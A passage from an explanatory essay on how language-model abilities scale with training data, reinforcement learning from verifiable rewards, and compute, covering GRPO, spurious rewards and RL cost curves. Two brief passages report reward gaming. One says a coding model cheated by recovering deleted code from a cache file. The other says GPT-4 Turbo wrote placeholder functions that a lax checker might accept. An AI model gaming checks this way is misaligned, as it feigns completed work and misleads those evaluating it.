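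Skills may also depend on one another, which the quantization model leaves out. Liu and colleagues followed nine open models through training on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and the matching composite task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late, and they mostly learned composite tasks after their components.

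The similar order in which the nine models learned skills may be weak evidence against the importance of frequency, even though two of them had trained on very different mixtures, one heavy in code and the other in ordinary prose. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts common in one large text collection tend to be common in others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across five collections. If skills are like facts in this respect, models trained on different collections would learn them in a similar order even if frequency alone determined that order. The composite tasks are better evidence that frequency isn't the only factor, because a model can't easily do the second step before the first, however often both appear in text.

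Other theories include this kind of dependence. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model as an alternative to the quantization model, and the two predict that the loss falls at different rates. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes further work in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If that is right, a model could still acquire a skill that rarely occurs in the training text once it has learned the skill's parts.

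### Knowledge and reasoning scale differently

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power must choose between a larger model and more text, because the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best choice depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of computing power and measured their loss on factual questions and on code. For a given amount of computing power, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for code.

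The training mixture could have caused this, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. So Roberts and colleagues varied both shares widely at the lowest level of compute. More data on a skill improved that skill, but with equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters than code did. The researchers suspect that knowledge is harder to compress, since a model must store each date separately but can apply one programming rule to many cases.

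Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a much larger difference by following models over time. Li wrote and collected 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a small museum opened. Nobody can deduce such a year. Even if a model can narrow it to a span of 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, and Li cites estimates that models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Across 93 open models, the number of parameters accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

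Li then compared models of the same size released at different times between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy on the obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, they gained 0.03 points a month, similar to the result on Li's own questions, though only 10 models had usable scores. The scores on GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA came from the companies that built the models.

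For nearly three years, developers found ways to improve reasoning without making models larger, but they found almost no ways to store a greater number of obscure facts in a model of the same size. The gains in reasoning could have come from better-chosen text or from reinforcement learning, and Li's comparison can't separate their effects.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that, within a family of models, knowledge scores rose more consistently with parameter count than reasoning scores did. In one family, the step up to 27 billion parameters brought a large gain in knowledge but only a modest one in reasoning.

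Model size and the frequency of a topic in the training data can partly make up for each other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for real academic references on 24 topics. For 16 open models, size accounted for 42% of the variation in quality, and the amount of published work on the topic accounted for a further 18%. In the curve they fitted, multiplying the parameters by ten helped about as much as multiplying the number of published works by 1,600. Larger models also tend to be better trained, so the curve may overstate the effect of size. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 out of 1 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 published works, compared with 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million. Smith co-founded the service that graded the references, but the other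 researchers checked it against human reviewers, who agreed with 94% of its verdicts.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model that gets a fact wrong may still have stored it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to a name or date and had it fill in what came next. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in several wordings.

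GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. So for these models, the pattern that Kandpal and colleagues found was mostly due to failures to recall stored facts. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) describes similar gains, with reasoning nearly doubling pass@k in some cases.

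Li found much less benefit from reasoning, which added 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models and nothing on the most obscure facts. The choice of facts probably explains the difference. Developers are likely to train on Wikipedia thoroughly, so large models have stored most of its facts, but they may never have stored many of Li's. Smaller models store fewer facts for reasoning to recover. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), reasoning raised the share of English-language facts known by a 12-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 11.7%, and about three quarters remained unknown. With a larger model, using 20 times as many tokens for reasoning added less than 5 points in Arabic.

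### Which skills does frequency predict?

Most of these studies compare common items with rare ones at a single moment, so they measure the level of a skill rather than its growth. The trend that Udandarao and colleagues found implies that common concepts don't improve faster than rare ones as training data grows. If each tenfold increase in examples adds 10 points, then ten times as much of every kind of text adds 10 points to both. The common concepts stay ahead, but they stop improving once they approach 100%.

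The table shows how much accuracy rose in Li's results with each tenfold increase in model parameters, from the best-known facts (level 1) to the most obscure (level 7).

| Level of obscurity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 7 | 14 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 2 |

Larger models improved little on the best-known facts, which even small models knew, or on the most obscure, which even large models didn't know. Li's method builds in some of this pattern because it used the performance of existing models to help sort the questions. But Smith and colleagues also found that larger models handled rarer material, without such sorting. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cited correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

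In line with the data-coverage hypothesis, frequency in the training data predicts which facts a model knows and which it will learn next. Contrary to the hypothesis, models don't improve fastest on the facts with the most text about them. Frequency also predicts well how models handle names and image concepts and, at least for older models, how they do on the familiar version of a task compared with an unusual one.

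The amount of training data predicts performance poorly when a short rule generates the answers. GPT-J needed few examples to convert decades to years, and o1-preview did well on most of the rare task versions that GPT-4 had failed. For mathematics and programming, it would be more useful to count procedures and their prerequisites, but these are much harder to count than names. Even that count might not explain why models of the same size gained 24 points a year on hard science questions, unless their training text improved just as quickly.

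## What does a checkable reward add to what imitation has taught?

Between 2023 and 2026, models of a given size improved greatly on hard science questions while learning almost no additional obscure facts. Reinforcement learning may explain part of that difference. A common way to train a model on a verifier's scores is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

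### GRPO on one problem

To see how GRPO works, suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 of these are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

1. The model writes a group of attempts, say eight. Two reach 47, and the other six forget to subtract and answer 53.
2. The verifier compares each answer with the key. The two right attempts score 1 and the rest score 0.
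3. The training program computes the mean of the eight scores, 0.25, and their standard deviation, 0.433.
4. It then gives each attempt an advantage, A = (score − mean) / standard deviation. The right attempts get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.
5. Finally, it adjusts the parameters to make every token of the right attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

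Because the eight advantages add up to zero, if all the attempts begin by counting the multiples of 3, the pushes on those tokens roughly cancel. Most of the effect falls where the attempts diverge, at the subtraction of 6. The model learns to subtract without seeing a worked solution. But GRPO doesn't distinguish good reasoning from luck, so an attempt that reached 47 through two offsetting errors would also get +1.73.

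An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing resources. Both methods limit how far one batch of attempts can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 gets no further push from that batch once it reaches 0.024.

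### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. For G independent attempts that each succeed with probability p,

P(group teaches something) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table gives this probability for groups of 16 and 64.

| Success rate p | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
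|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 47% |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed to find a rare success. At a success rate of p = 0.001, it takes about 1,000 attempts to get one group that contains a success, whether the attempts come in groups of 16 or 64. Imitation doesn't have this problem, because a model can learn from a worked solution that it would never have found itself. So if a model almost never gets a skill right, imitation usually has to raise its success rate before a verifier helps much.

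A model learns as rarely from a problem it has nearly mastered as from one it almost always fails, so developers need a supply of harder problems as training goes on. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same score and samples more. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took three to six times as many samples per batch in its experiments.

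The same average success rate can produce very different numbers of useful groups. If a model succeeds 1% of the time on every problem, 15% of groups of 16 attempts will be useful for training. If it succeeds half the time on 2% of the problems and never on the rest, its average is also 1%, but only 2% of groups will be useful. Those few problems are still valuable if learning from them helps the model start solving others.

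### Partial credit

A developer can also make a task learnable by scoring parts of it. In the experiment that gave 12 models the same research-reproduction task, each model had to program a game about a picture of a handwritten digit. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels, and a small network picks the winner from only six pixels. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

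Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass or fail, but models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote mostly correct programs with subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the competitive game cooperative. All three GPT-5.6 attempts substantially succeeded.

Multiplying probabilities can produce this pattern. A model that meets each of 14 requirements 70% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all 14 in only 0.7% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it will meet all 14 in 49% of attempts. With a pass-or-fail reward, the 70% model would get a useful signal from about a tenth of groups of 16 attempts. With a reward for each requirement, nearly every group would contain better and worse attempts to compare.

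The experiment shows that partial credit was available, but nobody trained a model on this list, so we don't know whether it would have sped up learning. Writing the list also required knowing what a correct program contains, which isn't possible for an unsolved research problem. Partial credit also gives a model more ways to earn reward without doing the work. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo wrote placeholder functions for the hardest parts, and a checker that wasn't thorough might have accepted them.

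*DeepSeekMath* used a form of partial credit in training. A second model scored each step of a solution, and this worked better than scoring the whole solution once.

### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known demonstration of GRPO came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic. Programs checked the answers, and the model received rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. It made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

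The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME competition with one attempt per problem, up from 15.6% at the start of training. Its responses grew much longer. It increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the layout.

But DeepSeek-V3-Base had already learned a great deal by imitation. Guo and colleagues note that its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this let the model generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen. Its starting score of 15.6% is consistent with that explanation. If the model had solved each training problem at that rate, about 93% of its groups of 16 attempts would have contained both correct and incorrect answers,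 giving it something to learn from.

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve problems it could never solve before, or that it became reliable on problems it used to solve occasionally. We can't tell which from a score based on single attempts.

### More reliable or more able?

*DeepSeekMath* had already reported a hint of the second. Reinforcement learning made its model's most common answer correct more often but didn't raise pass@k.

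Yue and colleagues tested this much more widely, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models before and after RLVR, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the models they had started from matched and then surpassed them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

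Some of the base model's successes may have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had answered correctly. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five out of six problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

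Yue and colleagues may have reached their conclusion because the training they examined was too short. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with measures to keep its attempts varied. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the project showed that longer training could expand what a model can solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes fell.

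In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, then tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. The table shows some results from both studies, before and after reinforcement learning.

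| Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems used in training (Yue and colleagues) | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% (256 attempts) |
| New mathematics problems (Yue and colleagues) | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% (256 attempts) |
| Graph colouring (Wu and colleagues) | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Counting legs (Wu and colleagues) | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |

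One likely reason that training makes a model lose solutions is that probabilities must add up to 1. When GRPO makes a common successful approach more probable, rarer approaches become less probable, including some that would have solved other problems. To test whether less varied output fully explained the loss, Yue and colleagues added randomness to the trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models had many attempts.

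Imitation didn't have this drawback in a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the same problems, one on worked solutions and the other with DAPO. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the DAPO copy solved 41% with one attempt, compared with 36% for the imitating copy. With 256 attempts, the imitating copy solved 67% and the DAPO copy 55%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model could solve more problems after imitating a stronger model's solutions. Unlike RLVR, imitation requires existing worked solutions.

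Whether this counts as creating ability depends partly on how we define ability. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. On graph colouring, the starting model always succeeded within 2,048 attempts, so by Wu and colleagues' measure it already had the ability. A user who asks only once would probably disagree, because training raised the chance of a right answer from 12% to 96%.

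The distinction matters more for predicting growth, because if reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at what it can already do occasionally, the gains must stop once it is reliable at all of that. Even on this view, the models in Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training methods had plenty of room left. Every trained model's score with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

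### Problems just beyond the base model's reach

Researchers rarely know everything a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to say whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial word problems. Each problem was a story about, say, the animals in a zoo, and took a known number of arithmetic operations to solve. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

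The base model learned by imitation from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO with problems from different ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO improved the model's score with one attempt but never its pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found.
- When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had scored almost zero. The largest gain was 42 points.
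- When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the benefit largely disappeared, as the signal formula would suggest.

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities comes from differences in the tasks tested. Studies that found no new ability mostly tested mathematics and programming, which are common in the text base models learn to imitate. Studies that did find new ability used artificial tasks that rarely appear in that text. They cite one by Yuan and colleagues, in which models learned through reinforcement learning to combine functions in ways they hadn't been trained on and the base model couldn't manage. For example, a model that can reverse a word and can double every letter might learn from rewards to do both in sequence.

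The ProRL results partly fit this explanation. Of the 48 questions that only the trained model solved, 39 were outside mathematics. The trained model also kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested. But most of the questions it could no longer solve after training were also outside mathematics.

Some of the disagreement also comes from how many attempts each study allows. Zhang and colleagues call a gain in pass@128 a true gain in capability, but a base model that fails 128 times might still succeed on the thousandth attempt. If Wu and colleagues had stopped at a handful of attempts, graph colouring would also have looked like a new ability.

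The most important practical result may be that training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped with problems of 15 to 20. Once a model solves some of the harder problems, it can train on those next. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeatedly selecting problems that the model fails on a first attempt but solves within several. A model could end up far beyond what imitation taught it, even if each round only strengthened solutions that it already found occasionally. How far it gets depends partly on computing power.

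The model still has to learn the basics from imitation. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the base model saw a second kind of story, such as one about teachers in schools. It saw these stories only in problems with two operations. When they made up 0% or 0.1% of the training text, GRPO failed to teach the model to solve longer problems of that kind. At 1%, GRPO succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

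One percent came to about 100 million tokens. The same share of DeepSeek-V3-Base's 14.8 trillion training tokens would be 148 billion, and few skills are that common. If the number of examples matters rather than the share, as the quantization model assumes, large models would need a far smaller percentage.

More imitation also helped on harder problems. Developers often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model keeps predicting the next token, but on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. With the same total computing power, mid-training followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Spending most of the computing power on mid-training and only a little on GRPO worked best on problems just beyond the original range, while the reverse split worked best on the hardest.

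These are tiny models doing school arithmetic, so the percentages won't carry over to large models. But a perfect verifier added almost nothing at 0.1% data coverage and a great deal at 1%, which is evidence against adding the effects of coverage and verifiability, as in g = c + a·D + b·V. Karpathy's formula multiplies the two and describes this pattern better, at least for skills that start from near zero.

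### Improvement from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens skills a model already has, the reward may not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers.

Training seems only to have drawn out an ability the model already had. Shao and colleagues point out that the model often reasons by writing code that it can't run. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. But such rewards often didn't improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models, so a study that tests a training method only on Qwen models may credit the method with gains that almost any reward would have produced.

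How can a random reward push a model in any consistent direction? Researchers have offered three explanations:

- **The limit on updates.** Shao and colleagues blame GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can change. A limit of 20% stops a token at 0.02 from rising past 0.024, but it never stops one at 0.9, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Random pushes therefore tend to favour what the model was already likely to write.
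- **Leaked test problems.** *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model managed 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.
- **The model's accuracy.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit's effect is too small to matter. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less harm.

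In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many points in training. They generated new grade-school arithmetic problems, which the model couldn't have memorised, and trained each copy for 500 steps with either correct or random rewards. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

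| Copy of the model | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in imitation (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Late in imitation (3.9 trillion tokens) | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Just after mid-training began | Large gain | +26.8 |

The middle row is strong evidence that a verifier can add a great deal. Correct rewards raised that copy from 2.5% to about 82%, while random rewards barely helped. The top row is equally strong evidence that imitation matters, because the same verifier barely improved a model trained on too little text.

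The bottom row is less secure, because random rewards can help a model but don't do so reliably. Four of the eight runs with random rewards ended between 59% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain. Across 12 copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three of them.

Mao and colleagues also trained two copies of the model, one from the end of the first stage and one from early mid-training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The mid-training copy gained more on average: 13.7 points versus 2.9 with one set of attempts, and 4.5 versus 0.6 with the other. Because both copies learned from the same attempts, the quality of the attempts can't explain the difference. The arithmetic problems were new, so leaked test answers can't explain all of the gains either.

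In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so this training must have made it use abilities it already had. They allow that it may only have learned a better way of producing its answers, and they didn't measure pass@k, which would help settle whether that was all it learned.

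These results also complicate forecasts based on a model's accuracy before reinforcement learning. Two copies of OLMo 2 both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but with the same correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. One possible reason, based on the signal formula, is that the copies had very different success rates on individual problems despite having the same average. They may also have differed in how easily they could build on a success, which a test of current accuracy would not reveal.

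## How do the gains from reinforcement learning grow with computing power?

A model that keeps moving on to problems it can barely solve may go far beyond what it learned from imitation, but each round of practice uses computing power. If each tenfold increase in computing power brings as much improvement as the last, skills with good verifiers should keep improving faster than other skills. If the returns shrink, or developers can't afford the next tenfold increase, their lead may be temporary. A forecast that extends recent progress in mathematics and programming would then be too high.

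### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring these returns. In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 back as a test. Its score on those 1,000 problems followed an S-shaped curve:

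R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, R is the share of attempts that succeed, and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited computing power. C_mid is the point at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the efficiency, which sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. (A and B have different meanings here from those in the scaling law for loss.)

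Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The formula gives these scores:

| GPU-hours | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 23.6% | 40.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |

The first two tenfold increases add 16 points each, and the third adds only 3.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, and correctly predicted the second half. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the kind of curve that describes gains from imitation, predicted an eventual score of 100% from the same data. The power law's prediction dropped to 74% when they left out more of the early training.

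Well past the midpoint, the S-curve also becomes a power law, with the gap to the ceiling shrinking in proportion to 1/C^B, but its exponent is much larger than the one for imitation. In the Pythia models, ten times as many parameters removed only about 17% of the loss that scaling could remove. Khatri and colleagues' best reinforcement learning method had a B of about 2, so ten times the computing power would remove about 99% of the remaining gap. The comparison is rough, since one curve relates loss to model size and the other relates success to computing power. Still, it suggests that the gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems end fairly abruptly, while imitation keeps producing small gains for a long time.

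The ceiling applies only to a particular model, training method and set of problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for longer slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much computing power for reinforcement learning. A developer whose model has stopped improving can switch to a setup with a higher ceiling, but the formula can't predict how often developers will find one.

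New problems help too, as long as they are hard enough. The software company Cursor released the coding model Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model began to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning. Cursor had prepared 25 times as many artificial tasks for it as for the previous version. In some, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

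### Predicting the curve from a short run

A developer would like to know the performance ceiling before paying for a long training run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps: the S-curve and a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points. The two often fitted almost equally well.

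The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used. The mathematics-only model stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the other model levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were also less reliable on programming and planning tests than on mathematics. Meta has reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model, but the middle of an S-curve also looks almost log-linear, so these gains don't rule out a ceiling.

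Imitation affects how quickly a model improves during reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models that had seen more games scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and they gained more from each tenfold increase in that amount. The pattern was similar for a model trained on mathematical text. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparable test on programming, in which three copies of a model imitated different amounts of code before identical reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss after imitation earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

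These results are further evidence that data coverage and verifiability multiply each other's effects. They also mean that a developer shouldn't put all new computing power into reinforcement learning. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) suggests, based on a simplified mathematical model, that the best share eventually falls and that imitation on the large body of text always gets the most computing power.

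Developers are also learning to use computing power for reinforcement learning more effectively. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and batch size follow power laws in computing power. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends sampling more problems when a run has few training steps, and more attempts per problem when it has many.

### Ord's estimates of the cost

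In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated the returns for leading commercial models from OpenAI's published charts. The AIME score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computing power to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% when 100 times as much was used for reinforcement learning. At that rate, Ord calculated, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much computing power. A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, showed a rise from 26% to 88% as the computing power used for training increased 10,000-fold.

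Ord then compared reinforcement learning with imitation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied the computing power used for imitation by about 100. According to earlier estimates, such a step helps about as much as using 1,000 times more computing power while answering. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does for the same gain, so matching one step would take about 1,000,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. This figure combines two rough conversions, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

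Such poor returns were still a bargain at first, because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If it uses r times as much computing power as imitation, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r):

| Reinforcement learning relative to imitation | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total after a tenfold increase | 1.09 times | 1.8 times | 5.5 times |

Ord cites an xAI chart suggesting that Grok 4 had reached 100% by July 2025. He concludes that cheap gains were nearly over and that further progress would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

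Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, questions how reliable these estimates are in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and that Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method gained more than twice as much as GRPO per tenfold increase in computing power. If OpenAI achieved a similar improvement, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to about 100.

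Longer reasoning also gets cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch's objections weaken Ord's numbers considerably, but they don't affect the arithmetic in the table. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, another tenfold increase in it requires a much larger total budget, regardless of how much the model improves.

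### One bit per attempt

Why might reinforcement learning need so much more computing power than imitation? In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares how much information the two methods give a model. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

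H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. Very easy tasks are as uninformative as very hard ones, which is also why models trained with GRPO learn little from either.

Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model trained by imitation can soon guess much of what comes next. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 new bits during most of training.

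Suppose an agent writes a million tokens of reasoning and code for one long coding task, and a set of tests then passes or fails. The result gives the model at most 1 bit of information, while imitating a million tokens of human text would give it about 3 million bits. Even if the agent makes 16 attempts, writing 16 million tokens in all, the results carry at most 16 bits, about as much as five tokens of text. For a competition problem that takes 12,000 tokens per attempt, the result still gives at most 1 bit, compared with about 36,000 from imitating the same amount of text. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks therefore yields less information for the same computing power, even with a perfect verifier.

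However, the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model improves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, each marked right or wrong. Those marks gave it at most 5.3 million bits, about as much information as 1.8 million tokens of text, yet its AIME score rose fivefold. Ord acknowledges that some bits are more valuable than others, because it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt worked but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

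Developers can also give the model more information than a final score. Attempts by Cursor's model can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it is hard to tell from a single score which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the model's token probabilities change. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder. This is close to imitation, except that the model learns from its own predictions with the reminder instead of from someone else's examples.

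### Has the predicted slowdown appeared?

OpenAI used ten times as much computing power to train o3 as it had used for o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) argued that such growth could last only while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow no faster than that once it made up a large share of the total. Epoch AI thought this could happen by 2026.

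When computing power grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of three to five. Even if returns stayed log-linear and no model was near its ceiling, the gains from extra reinforcement learning would arrive about a fifth as fast.

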